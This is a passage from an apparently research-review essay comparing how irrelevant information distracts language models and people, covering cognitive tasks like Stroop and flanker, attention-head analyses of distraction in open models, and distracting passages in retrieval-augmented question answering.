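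*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turned 13 psychological tasks into text and gave them to 54 open-weight models with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. It compared the results with data from people who had taken the original tests, including 521 people for the Stroop task. In the text version of the Stroop task, a written colour label replaces the ink. If the word is "red" and the label is "blue", the correct answer is blue.

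| | Accuracy, word and colour match | Accuracy, word and colour conflict | Drop in points | Answered with the word when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.1 | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 5.1 | 4.2% |

The conflicting word lowered the models' scores by about seven times as many points as it lowered people's. The tendency to answer with the word was stronger than in people in all 23 model families, so a few bad models don't explain the average. Some models may have misunderstood the task, however. A model that always repeats the word scores 100% when word and colour match and 0% when they conflict. That pattern could come from extreme distraction, but it could equally come from misreading the instructions. Hou and colleagues point out that good scores on the matching items don't rule out a misreading.

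Larger models did much better. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, scores fell by about 9 points on average, only 4.3 points more than people's, and six of the nine showed no more interference than people did. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −3.1 to 14.2 points, so these models may be no worse than people or a good deal worse. A separate analysis across all the model sizes found no reliable relation between size and interference. The nine models also belong to only six families, and Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so the comparison leaves out the strongest systems of 2026.

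The flanker task used text arrows, and the models had to answer LEFT or RIGHT. Conflicting neighbours raised the error rate by 12.5 points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 18 of the 54 models did better than guessing when all the arrows pointed the same way. The other 36 had little accuracy to lose, as with Gemma2b in the no-op test. Among the 18, conflicting arrows raised errors by 31.9 points more than in people.

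In an earlier experiment, described in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models from 2024 strings of letters and told them to answer A if the middle letter was X or C, and L if it was B or V. In XXCXX, the surrounding letters call for the same answer as the middle letter, and in BBCBB they call for the other answer. The team used 32 strings and 30 versions of the prompt. The models were nearly perfect on matching strings but got about 40–60% of the conflicting ones right. In earlier studies, people got about 93–96% of conflicting strings right.

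The models did no better than chance on the conflicting strings, which is 50% with two possible answers. If they had simply followed the flankers, they would have got nearly all of these strings wrong. de Langis and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble inhibiting a response or understanding the idea of a centre. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several characters, which could make the middle letter of BBCBB hard to find even without any conflict. Testing flankers that call for neither answer would help to separate these explanations, because a model that also fails with those has trouble finding the middle. The models tested were small and medium-sized, date from two years ago, and answered without any written reasoning, so the result should not be assumed to hold for current models.

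### What the text versions leave out

Both tasks were designed for people under time pressure. Flanker responses typically take 300 to 500 milliseconds, and much of the interference shows up as slower responses. Someone who sees the word "red" in blue ink can slow down slightly and still say "blue", so the five-point drop in accuracy understates how much the word interfered. The text version is untimed, so it measures only accuracy.

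It also removes the conflict between reading a word and seeing its colour. People find it easier to read the word than to name the ink, but a language model receives both the word and the colour label as text and has to give the label and ignore the word. No person took this version. People with a printed sheet and no time limit would probably get nearly everything right, in which case 92.5% is too low a standard and the real gap is wider than the published one. But 51 of the 54 models had to answer directly, without the time to think that an untimed person would have. The comparison is unfair in both directions, so the size of the gap shouldn't be taken literally.

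Another task in the set, the go/no-go task, shows how much time pressure can matter. People press a button for one colour and must hold back for another. They wrongly pressed on 21.4% of the trials that called for holding back, while none of the nine largest models ever did. This is weak evidence that the models have better self-control than people, because the text version has no time limit for responding and haste probably causes many of the human errors.

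One possible substitute for reaction time is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. De Langis and colleagues found that this probability tended to be lower on conflicting strings, even when the model answered correctly. This resembles hesitation, though a probability and a delay are different measurements. The length of a model's reasoning would be a poor substitute, since some distractors lengthen it and others shorten it.

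### Different errors behind similar effects

People and models are both less accurate when a word conflicts with a colour, but models' errors are more often the distracting word. On the conflicting items, the distracting word made up about 84% of models' errors (37.6 of 44.5 points) and 56% of people's (4.2 of 7.5 points). People's share may be lower because a timed test also records slips of the finger and late responses.

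In the n-back task, by contrast, models make many errors that have nothing to do with the distractor. Participants see a series of letters and decide whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter in the wrong position. People and models both accepted lures more often than other non-matching letters, but models also accepted 32.8% of those other letters, against 7.1% for people. The models were bad at the whole task, which the effect of lures alone would not show. They accepted true matches only 4.8 percentage points more often than lures, compared with 36.7 points for people. Only the three models that reason at length before answering separated matches from lures better than people did.

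On word problems, children and models are most alike in the kind of mistake they make. Marzocchi and colleagues found that irrelevant information mainly made inattentive children choose the wrong procedure, while differences in calculation errors were less evident. The small model trained on plain GSM-DC problems also failed mostly by using the wrong quantities. But gibberish mostly made gpt-5.4 miscalculate on MMLU-Pro, so a similarity between children and models on one kind of distractor may not extend to another.

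Comparing which distractors do the most damage is harder because the tests varied different things. Verbal information disturbed the inattentive children more than numerical information did. The GSM-IC result sounds similar, since the topic of the added sentence mattered much more than the size of its number, but Shi and colleagues did not compare numerical sentences with purely verbal ones.

Difficulty for people can be a poor guide to difficulty for models even on very simple tasks. In CogBattery, the participants repeated digits forwards or backwards. These are the accuracies for two conditions:

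| | Nine digits forwards | Three digits backwards |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.7% | 96.1% |
| Models | 75.0% | 61.1% |

Repeating nine digits is harder for people than reversing three, but easier for the models. Nine digits overload human memory, whereas the models have the digits in the prompt and only need to copy them. Reversing even three requires an extra operation. Longer lists and backward recall were harder for both groups, so human difficulty predicts the direction of each effect but not which of these two tasks is harder. Digit span involves no distractors, but the same difference in memory applies to word problems. Passolunghi and colleagues attribute children's errors to the limits of memory, but a model has the entire problem in its prompt throughout. If it uses the wrong fact, the cause must be something other than forgetting the right one.

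### A test on identical problems

Neither the studies of children nor GSM-IC nor CogBattery gave people and current models the same maths problems with distractors. Even so, it is reasonable to say that irrelevant information can mislead both. Errors caused by superfluous information therefore don't prove that a system isn't reasoning, since many schoolchildren make such errors too. But models may err for different reasons than children do, and the available figures don't show whether a current model is more distractible than a typical adult.

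Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe suitable problems in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*. They complain that many existing distractors are too easy to spot, such as the humidity in a pet shop when the question is about cats. Once students or models notice that such sentences never matter, the challenge disappears. They therefore had a language model write distractors about the things already in the problem. In one example, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with eight. A medium pizza has 12 slices, but he doesn't buy any, so the answer is 48. Nobody could reasonably argue that the medium pizza belongs in the total, so the problem avoids the objection that some no-op clauses are ambiguous.

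The two versions of each problem would have to go to different people, because anyone who had just solved the plain one would remember it. A model can be given both. People and models should get the same instructions, so either both or neither should be warned that some of the information may be unnecessary. The captain's age problem suggests that such a warning could matter a lot for pupils, who may be doing what they think the teacher expects.

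To find out whether the same distractors mislead people and models, researchers would calculate each problem's accuracy drop for both groups and correlate the two sets of drops. This takes many people. If 50 people solve each version of a problem and about 90% get it right, the standard error of the drop is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 6 percentage points. Most drops could be smaller than that, in which case the noise would hide a real correlation. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 450 people for each version. Models need repeated runs for the same reason, but those are much cheaper than recruiting more people.

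## Experiments inside the network

Accuracy scores can show that irrelevant text changes a model's answers, but not how. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can record the calculations behind an answer, alter one part of them and see whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments use very short prompts. In one example, the irrelevant sentence "Computers perform efficiently" comes before "The capital of Germany is", which a model should continue with "Berlin".

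### From prompt to prediction

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers (Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32). Each layer adds its output to each token's list, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, it divides its attention, which always adds up to 1, among that token and the earlier ones, and adds a mixture of information from them in those proportions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, or 1,024 in all. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. If x is the residual stream that enters a layer:

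- after the attention heads: x′ = x + the sum of the heads' outputs
- after the MLP: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The prediction comes from the last token, in this case "is". After the final layer, the model turns the residual stream there into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits ℓ into probabilities:

P(Berlin) = exp(ℓ for Berlin) / the sum of exp(ℓ) over all tokens

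The gold-logit shift is the change in the correct token's logit when text is added to the prompt. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, give these values for the example:

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
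| Computers perform efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The fifth sentence in full is "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently". It lowers the logit almost as much as the false statement about Munich.

The odds of "Berlin" are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. If all other logits stay fixed, a fall of 2.3 in the logit for "Berlin" multiplies these odds by e^−2.3, or about 0.10. A probability of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) would fall to 66% (1.9 to 1), and a probability of 80% would fall to 29%.

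A fall in the correct token's logit can greatly overstate the harm, because in practice the other logits move too. If every logit fell by 2.3, no probability would change. *Llama See, Llama Do* reports that irrelevant sentences lowered the correct token's logit by an average of 1.23 in Llama-3.1-8B, but its average probability only fell from 38% to 35%. With the other logits fixed, a token at 38% would have dropped to about 15%. This comparison is rough because both figures are averages over many questions, but the logits of competing answers must have fallen by much of the same amount. Kukreja and colleagues' data show the same pattern for Mistral-7B, where short irrelevant sentences lowered the correct token's logit by 0.71 but its lead over the best competitor by only 0.11.

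### Words that become more likely because they appeared

In contextual entrainment, tokens that have appeared in the prompt become more likely to come next, whether or not they are relevant. For example, putting "Computers" in the prompt raises the logit of "Computers" as the next word. *Llama See, Llama Do* measured this effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, using questions about simple facts such as capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit. It placed one of four distractors before each question: a fact of the same type about something else, a fact of an unrelated type, a single random word, or a false statement. The distracting token became more likely in every case. In Llama-3.1-8B, its logit rose by an average of 4.9 with a fact of an unrelated type and 4.0 with a random word.

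To find the heads responsible, the researchers attached an on/off switch to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct and distracting tokens while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capitals, this picked out 36 heads. Switching them off nearly eliminated the effect on the distracting token:

| | Heads on | Heads off |
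|---|---|---|
| Logit without the added fact | 8.75 | 7.87 |
| Logit with the added fact | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Average rank without the added fact | 1,757 | 1,707 |
| Average rank with the added fact | 38 | 1,290 |

The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so on this test entrainment made the wrong city more likely without making it the model's first choice.

The paper reports that switching off these heads had little effect on other abilities, but the evidence is mixed. Accuracy on spelling and translation fell by at most 3 points when a correct answer anywhere in the top three predictions counted. For the 15 types of fact, however, the altered model's top-three and top-ten accuracies are identical in every row, so one column is probably a copy of the other. When only the first prediction counted, a measure the paper calls unstable, accuracy fell from 72.0% to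 54.5% for naming a landmark's country and rose from 37.0% to 60.3% for naming a country's language.

The search found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each type of fact, and the paper concludes that the heads are specific to the task. But repeated searches on the same task also found different sets. Five searches on capitals found 60 to 96 heads each, and for any two of these searches, only 32% to 55% of the heads found by either were found by both.

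Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this conclusion on 19 types of fact. They looked for the 80 most important heads for each type and for a mixture of all the types. On average, a set for one type shared 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The mixed set also countered the distractor slightly better than the specific sets. Heads found for one type still worked best on that type, so Zheng and Shi describe a shared core with more specialised heads around it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, also found shared heads, 2% to 4% of the total, that control a model's tendency to repeat whole sentences from the prompt.

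Larger models can be less prone to entrainment from some kinds of context and more prone to it from others. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the boost that a false statement gave to the wrong answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30, but the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The boost from irrelevant sentences grew by about 23% with each tenfold increase in size. Liu and Chu found that entrainment weakened with size in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Their factual tests used sentences closely related to the question, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, and entrainment from related sentences also declined with size in *Better and Worse with Scale*.

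### Why "Berlin" loses support

Entrainment explains why "Computers" becomes more likely, but it explains very little of the change in the probability of "Berlin". In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of an irrelevant word rose about thirtyfold but only reached 0.25%, so the other tokens lost almost no probability to it. A higher logit for "Computers" also doesn't lower the logit of "Berlin".

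*The Intrusion Pathway* looks for the cause of that second change in five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. All are base models, without further training to follow instructions, and have at most about 8 billion parameters. The researchers put irrelevant sentences or passages of about 100 tokens before factual questions and before a task about who received an object. For each question, they normally used the most damaging sentence from a pool, so the size of the losses doesn't represent the effect of ordinary text. Randomly chosen sentences produced the same pattern.

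They first checked whether the irrelevant text damages the information about Germany. As "Germany" passes through the layers, the MLPs add information associated with it, a process the researchers call enrichment. They measured this by how strongly the MLPs' output favoured the subject's own attributes over another subject's. Adding an irrelevant sentence left this measure effectively unchanged. The MLPs also enriched the irrelevant words, so "Computers" gained associations unrelated to the question.

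Some attention heads then copy the irrelevant words to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. When the researchers replaced the information from one word with that from another, keeping each head's attention fixed, the heads' output shifted towards the new word. These heads copy much more when the prompt repeats a pattern. If "A B" appears and then "A" appears again, they promote "B". When the researchers removed the first "A", only 7% to 26% of the effect remained. The sentence about computers contains no repeated pattern, so only the weaker copying applies to it. Blocking eight copying heads from the irrelevant text changed the correct answer's logit by about 0.01 or less in four of the five models, which suggests that their copying does little to lower the logit of "Berlin" directly.

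Other attention heads, in the middle layers, pick out the answer when the prompt states it. They gave 19% to 27% of their attention to a correct answer stated in the right form, but only about 1% to unrelated text. They give little attention to the mention of computers, yet the logit of "Berlin" still falls.

To see how much of the loss passes through the middle layers, the researchers ran each model with and without the added text. They took the output of every attention head in the middle third of the layers, at the last token, from the run without it and put it into the run with it. They did the same with helpful text that states the answer:

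| Model | Logit change, short / long irrelevant text | Share of loss recovered, short / long | Benefit of helpful text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 / −1.88 | 61% / 54% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 / −1.57 | 57% / 60% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 / −1.23 | 90% / 71% | 45% |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 / −1.72 | 41% / 53% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 / −0.48 | no loss / −6% | 33% |

Kukreja and colleagues summarise these results as recovering 41–90% of the loss from irrelevant text and removing 45–87% of the benefit from helpful text. Those ranges fit four of the models but not Qwen, where short irrelevant text raised the correct logit and the procedure recovered none of the loss from long irrelevant text. The reduced benefit from helpful text is unsurprising, because the procedure replaces the heads' output with what they would have produced without any added text.

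### The intrusion heads

The researchers then looked for individual heads that attend to the irrelevant text and give the correct answer less support when it is present. They gave each head h an intrusion score:

s(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ × max(0, bᵢ − cᵢ)

N is the number of prompts. For prompt i, aᵢ is the share of the head's attention from the last token that goes to the irrelevant text. The head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit is bᵢ without that text and cᵢ with it. The score is the average drop in this contribution when the irrelevant text is added, weighted by the head's attention to that text.

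Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Berlin" when the question stands alone. When the sentence about computers comes before the question, the head adds only 0.2 and gives that sentence 40% of its attention. This prompt contributes 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.12 to the average. If the head instead adds more to the logit with the sentence present, the prompt contributes 0.

The highest-scoring heads are the intrusion heads. The score selects heads whose support for the correct answer falls, so that fall is not independent evidence about them. Kukreja and colleagues traced the fall by splitting each head's output into the part drawn from the irrelevant text and the part drawn from everything else. The first part promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the second part, which includes the words of the question, contributed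 less.

A head's attention adds up to 1, so any attention to the irrelevant text is taken from elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, the selected heads moved 25 percentage points of attention to the irrelevant text, including 9 from words that express the relation, such as "capital". That could explain some of the lost support. In Llama-3.1-8B they moved only 9 points, 8 of them from a marker at the start of the text. The loss of direct support was also much smaller in Llama (0.06) than in GPT-2 XL (2.95), although the two models' numbers are not on the same scale. This explanation therefore fits GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, better than it fits Llama.

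### Blocking the heads on longer tasks

Masking the irrelevant text is more practical than restoring the middle layers' output because it doesn't require a second run without the distractor. It stops selected heads from attending to that text from the last token. Each head's remaining attention then scales up to total 100%. If a head gave 20% of its attention to the masked text, its contributions from the rest of the prompt grow by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

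The researchers chose about ten heads in each model (roughly 1% of the total), leaving out those that fetch answers from helpful text. They kept the same heads for four other tasks: the arithmetic problems of GSM-DC and GSM-IC, HotpotQA, whose questions each need two encyclopedia passages, and PubMedQA, which asks about medical abstracts. The figures are the share of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered:

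| Task | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Oracle replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The twenty heads include some that also fetch useful information, which may be why masking them recovered less.

The oracle replacement copies the whole residual stream at the last token from a run without the distractors and inserts it at every step of generating the answer. This requires the prompt without the distractors, and anyone who has that prompt could use the model's answer to it instead. In three of the four models, the replacement also happens at layer 30 of 32, when the prediction is nearly complete. A recovery close to 100% is therefore expected in those models and gives little evidence of where the damage began.

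Masking ten heads is the more interesting result, but its average hides a very uneven effect. These are the HotpotQA accuracies for two of the models, which scored 68% (Llama) and 72% (Mistral) without distractors:

| Irrelevant paragraphs | Llama, no mask | Llama, ten heads masked | Mistral, no mask | Mistral, ten heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 44% | 40% | 42% |
| 6 | 22% | 56% | 30% | 59% |
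| 8 | 18% | 47% | 24% | 58% |

With the mask, both models scored higher with six irrelevant paragraphs than with four. If the mask only removed part of the distraction, more paragraphs should not have improved the score.

Small samples may be part of the reason. On HotpotQA and PubMedQA, every score without a mask is an even percentage, as it would be on a test of 50 questions. Several of the scores with a mask are odd, so they probably come from a different number of questions. With 50 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. The recovery on PubMedQA also falls from 63.3% to 45.3% when the researchers compare all the interventions on the same set of conditions.

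Masking the ten heads also had almost no effect on the factual prompts used to select them. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the correct logit by 0.009 with short irrelevant text and 0.015 with long text, at most about 1% of the loss. Yet the same mask recovered 71% of the accuracy that the model had lost on GSM-IC. The mask may help there in a way the analysis of "Berlin" doesn't capture. Masking ten randomly chosen heads on the same tasks would show how much the choice of heads matters.

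### A shared mechanism within a model

Kukreja and colleagues recalculated the intrusion scores for each of the six tasks. In each of the four models, at least nine of the top ten heads from factual recall were also in the top ten for every other task. The same pattern appeared when the distractor concerned physics, another country or a different fact about the same country, and when it came after the question. These results favour a shared mechanism within each model, because separate weaknesses for arithmetic, medicine and geography would probably involve different heads.

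The overlap may simply reflect how strongly these heads contribute to predictions in general. Most intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, close to the prediction. Heads that contribute strongly to predictions of every kind have more support to lose, so they could score high on any task even if the errors had different causes. Agreement between the scores also doesn't show that the heads cause the same error. The masking results are better evidence that they do, but those results are uneven.

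Distraction seems to involve more than one process, even within one model. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads is among the 36 that *Llama See, Llama Do* found for capitals. Chance alone would give an average overlap of only 0.7 heads, so finding none is unsurprising, but there is no sign that the two sets are the same. One set makes distracting words more likely, and the other reduces support for the correct answer, so a model could be prone to one problem without the other. Scores from many models are needed to tell whether models that resist one kind of distractor also resist others.

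The circuit analysis covers only the next token after a short prompt. The GSM-IC tests include written solutions, but only to school problems that take a few steps. In long reasoning, a model can make an early mistake and build on it for thousands of tokens, or stop before checking its answer, as models did when the prompt contained Shakespeare. A weaker logit for one correct token might lead to such failures, but these experiments can't show whether it does. Researchers could test this by masking the intrusion heads of an open reasoning model while it works on long problems and seeing whether it resumes checking its answers.

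## Experiments with retrieved documents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose or wrote the distractors. A system that answers from retrieved documents collects its own, because its search step picks passages that resemble the question. One common kind of search turns the question and every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of passage d for question q is

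s(q, d) = q · d

Many retrieval systems represent the question and each passage as lists of numbers, score each passage by the dot product of the two lists (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), and put the highest-scoring passages into the prompt. A passage about the right people and events scores highly whether or not it contains the answer. In GSM-IC, irrelevant sentences on the topic of the problem did the most harm, and a search engine selects for on-topic text. Many systems also take a fixed number of passages, such as the top five, even when only one passage in the collection answers the question.

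### Distraction and misplaced trust

One of the questions that Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) used in *The Power of Noise* is who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in Star Wars, before Han Solo. The last example here is invented, and the others come from their prompts:

| Kind of document | Example |
|---|---|
| Useful | Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game |
| Random | The version history of the Android operating system |
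| Related but unhelpful | Han Solo and Chewbacca lost the ship to thieves and later reclaimed it |
| Misleading | Han Solo bought the ship from Jabba the Hutt |

The passage about the thieves gives no good reason to doubt that the answer is Lando Calrissian. If a model answers correctly with the useful passage but incorrectly when this one is added, it has been distracted.

The misleading document contradicts the correct answer, like the page that gives Sydney as Australia's capital. A model that sees only this document may reasonably give the document's answer, "Jabba the Hutt". If the prompt also contains the useful passage, the best response would mention that the two disagree. Better reading comprehension would prevent distraction, but a model that understands a false document perfectly can still accept its claims.

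### One related passage or many random ones

Cuconasu and colleagues gave four small open models 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, each with the Wikipedia passage that answers it. They then added either high-ranking passages without the answer or random ones. These are the accuracies of Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, in percent:

| Passages added | Related, useful passage last | Related, useful passage first | Random, useful passage last | Random, useful passage first |
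|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 48.6 | 47.3 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 26.4 | 56.1 | 31.1 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 23.5 | 55.9 | 34.7 |

The paper reports that adding a single related passage cut accuracy by up to 0.24, or 25%. These figures are inconsistent, because a loss of 0.24 is 25% only for a model that starts at 96%, and none of the four models scored above 56.4%. The largest such loss in the main results is 13.6 percentage points, or 24% of Llama2's accuracy, so 0.24 is probably the relative loss. The added passages are ordinary Wikipedia text, so distraction causes most of these errors.

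The paper's more surprising claim is that random documents can help. When the useful passage came last, next to the question, adding 14 random passages raised Llama2's accuracy to 58.6%, but adding only one lowered it by 7.8 points. When the useful passage came first, random passages lowered accuracy by up to 25 points. Random passages raised MPT-7B's accuracy in most arrangements and lowered Falcon-7B's in all of them. The headline gain of 35% is relative and comes from a different test, in which the prompt might not contain the answer. In that test, putting 15 random passages before four retrieved ones raised Llama2's accuracy by 6.6 points, from 18.7% to 25.3%.

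Random documents look less helpful in later work. They lowered the average scores of the larger models in NoisyBench. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled 128,000-token prompts with either one repeated sentence or random Wikipedia passages. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% with the repeated sentence and 49.0% with the random passages. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) found that two random documents hardly changed the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and four lowered it by 1.5 points.

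Random documents can still be nearly harmless, but the large gains have not reappeared. However, both 2026 retrieval studies put the useful document at a random position, so they don't directly test the arrangement that worked best for Llama2.

### A distraction score for passages

Related passages also differ in how much harm they do. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question and one passage without the answer, and tell it to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

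DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A model that gives NO-RESPONSE a probability of 97% gets a score of 0.03 for that passage. The test takes little compute because the researchers only need the probability of the first token of NO-RESPONSE, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

The score measures how likely a model is to answer rather than abstain, which can depend on more than how distracting the passage is. Falcon-3-3B often ignored the instruction to abstain, so almost every passage scored as distracting for it. A model may also answer from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score to rank passages for the same question, since these other causes should affect all of their scores about equally.

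Researchers tested the distraction score by adding one passage to a prompt that already contained a useful passage. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points when the added passage scored below 0.2, and by 5.9 to 11.5 points when it scored above 0.8. High-scoring passages hurt Llama-3.3-70B the least, lowering its accuracy from 81.1% to 75.2%.

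### Do models agree on what is distracting?

Amiraz and colleagues report very high rank correlations between the distraction scores from different models, and argue that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage rather than the model. The gibberish tests suggested the opposite, since different models were distracted on different questions. One possible reason is that a near-miss passage contains something specific to mistake for the answer, while gibberish doesn't.

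Models can rank passages similarly and still differ greatly on a particular one. These are the scores of three passages from the paper's examples:

| Question | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Falcon-3-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did *One Piece* first air on Cartoon Network? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which film has the song "On the Road Again"? | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
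| Who started "roses are red"? | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

High agreement about passages also doesn't show that the most distractible models here are the ones that do worst on maths problems with distractors.

The three passages cause different kinds of error:

- *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network in April 2005. The distractor, a real Wikipedia passage, mentions that episodes with a new English dub aired there in September 2007. Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date even when the useful passage was in the prompt, which is distraction. When the 2007 passage is all a model has, as in the scoring test, that date is a fair guess, which may be why every model scored 1.00.
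- "On the Road Again" is from *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a common but incorrect belief. Falcon-3-3B named that film. It can't have been trusting the passage, which rejects this answer.
- The useful passage traces "roses are red" to lines that Edmund Spenser wrote in 1590. Another passage by Claude traces the earliest such verses to medieval French poetry, and Llama-3.1-8B gave that as its answer. Medieval poetry is older than 1590, so a reader who believed both passages could reasonably conclude the same. This looks like misplaced trust.

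The distraction score can be high in all three cases, so it can't distinguish misreading a passage from believing it. Among the passages that Claude wrote, those that presented a wrong answer as uncertain scored highest on average, and those that only discussed a related topic scored lowest. Some of the generated passages' effect may therefore come from the model trusting them.

### Why better search returns worse distractors

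Amiraz and colleagues removed every passage that contained or implied the answer from the search results, then scored how distracting the rest were. Passages near the top of the list were more distracting than those further down. When they added a reranker, a second model that reads each passage alongside the question and reorders the list, the wrong passages in the top five were even more distracting.

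Better search engines would be expected to return more distracting irrelevant passages because they filter out most of the obvious mistakes, which a language model can easily ignore. The mistakes that remain resemble an answer closely enough for the search engine to return them, so they also tend to mislead the language model. Cuconasu and colleagues saw something similar when they switched to a retriever trained on hard negatives. One related passage from it lowered Llama2's accuracy to 40.7%, compared with 42.8% for a passage from their usual retriever.

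These comparisons don't show that a worse search engine would give better answers, because they leave out the main benefit of a good search, which is finding the useful passage more often. In the more realistic test in *The Power of Noise*, the top result contained a correct answer 29.7% of the time with the better search method and 25.0% with the worse one. Llama2 answered 20.1% of the questions correctly with the better method and 16.2% with the worse one.

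### Training on distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues also trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results, another used reranked results, and a third used the most distracting passages they could find or generate. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B on new questions from the same source, in percent:

| Training passages | Answer in a passage | Answer in no passage | All questions |
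|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 | 12.8 | 40.3 |
| Search results | 62.4 | 21.0 | 46.9 |
| Reranked results | 63.2 | 19.9 | 47.0 |
| Most distracting | 59.8 | 32.0 | 49.4 |

The largest overall gain over the other two training sets was about 7.5 points, for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on a different set of questions. The 8B model's advantage came from questions that no passage answered, where it had to rely on memory. When a passage contained the answer, this version did worse than the two trained on ordinary results. It seems to have learned to ignore bad passages more than to pick out the good one.

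The training sets differ not only in difficulty but also in how many prompts include a useful passage. Half of the prompts in the most distracting set had none. The published scores imply that only about a fifth of the test prompts made from ordinary search results had none, and the training prompts made the same way were probably similar. The model trained on the most distracting set therefore had more practice at answering from memory, which could explain part of its gain. Training sets with equal numbers of prompts without a useful passage would separate the effect of this practice from the effect of difficulty.

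### How many hard negatives it takes

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao and colleagues kept the prompt length fixed and varied the share of hard negatives. Each prompt contained a useful Wikipedia passage, plus a mixture of hard negatives and either random passages or a repeated filler sentence ("The grass is green"). They used 200 questions per condition and had a model check that the hard negatives didn't contain the answer. Because these passages merely lack the answer, the results again concern distraction, although the conference version has "misleading" in its title where the preprint has "distracting".

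These are accuracies in percent on the Google questions, with repeated filler making up the rest:

| Share of hard negatives | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen3-Next-80B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 89.0 | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| 5% | 90.0 | 76.0 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| 20% | 91.0 | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| 40% | 85.0 | 66.0 | 82.0 |
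| 100% | 82.5 | 62.0 | 77.5 |

They summarise each curve with a drop ratio:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If every hard negative did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. For Llama in the long prompt it is 14.5 / 25, or 0.58, so more than half of the loss comes from the first tenth of the hard negatives. (The paper's text gives this figure for Qwen2.5-7B, but its tables give 0.63 for that model.) The pattern is weaker for the largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which has a ratio of 0.50 on these questions and 0.22 on another set, PopQA. In the 4,000-token prompt, the first tenth caused no loss for Llama.

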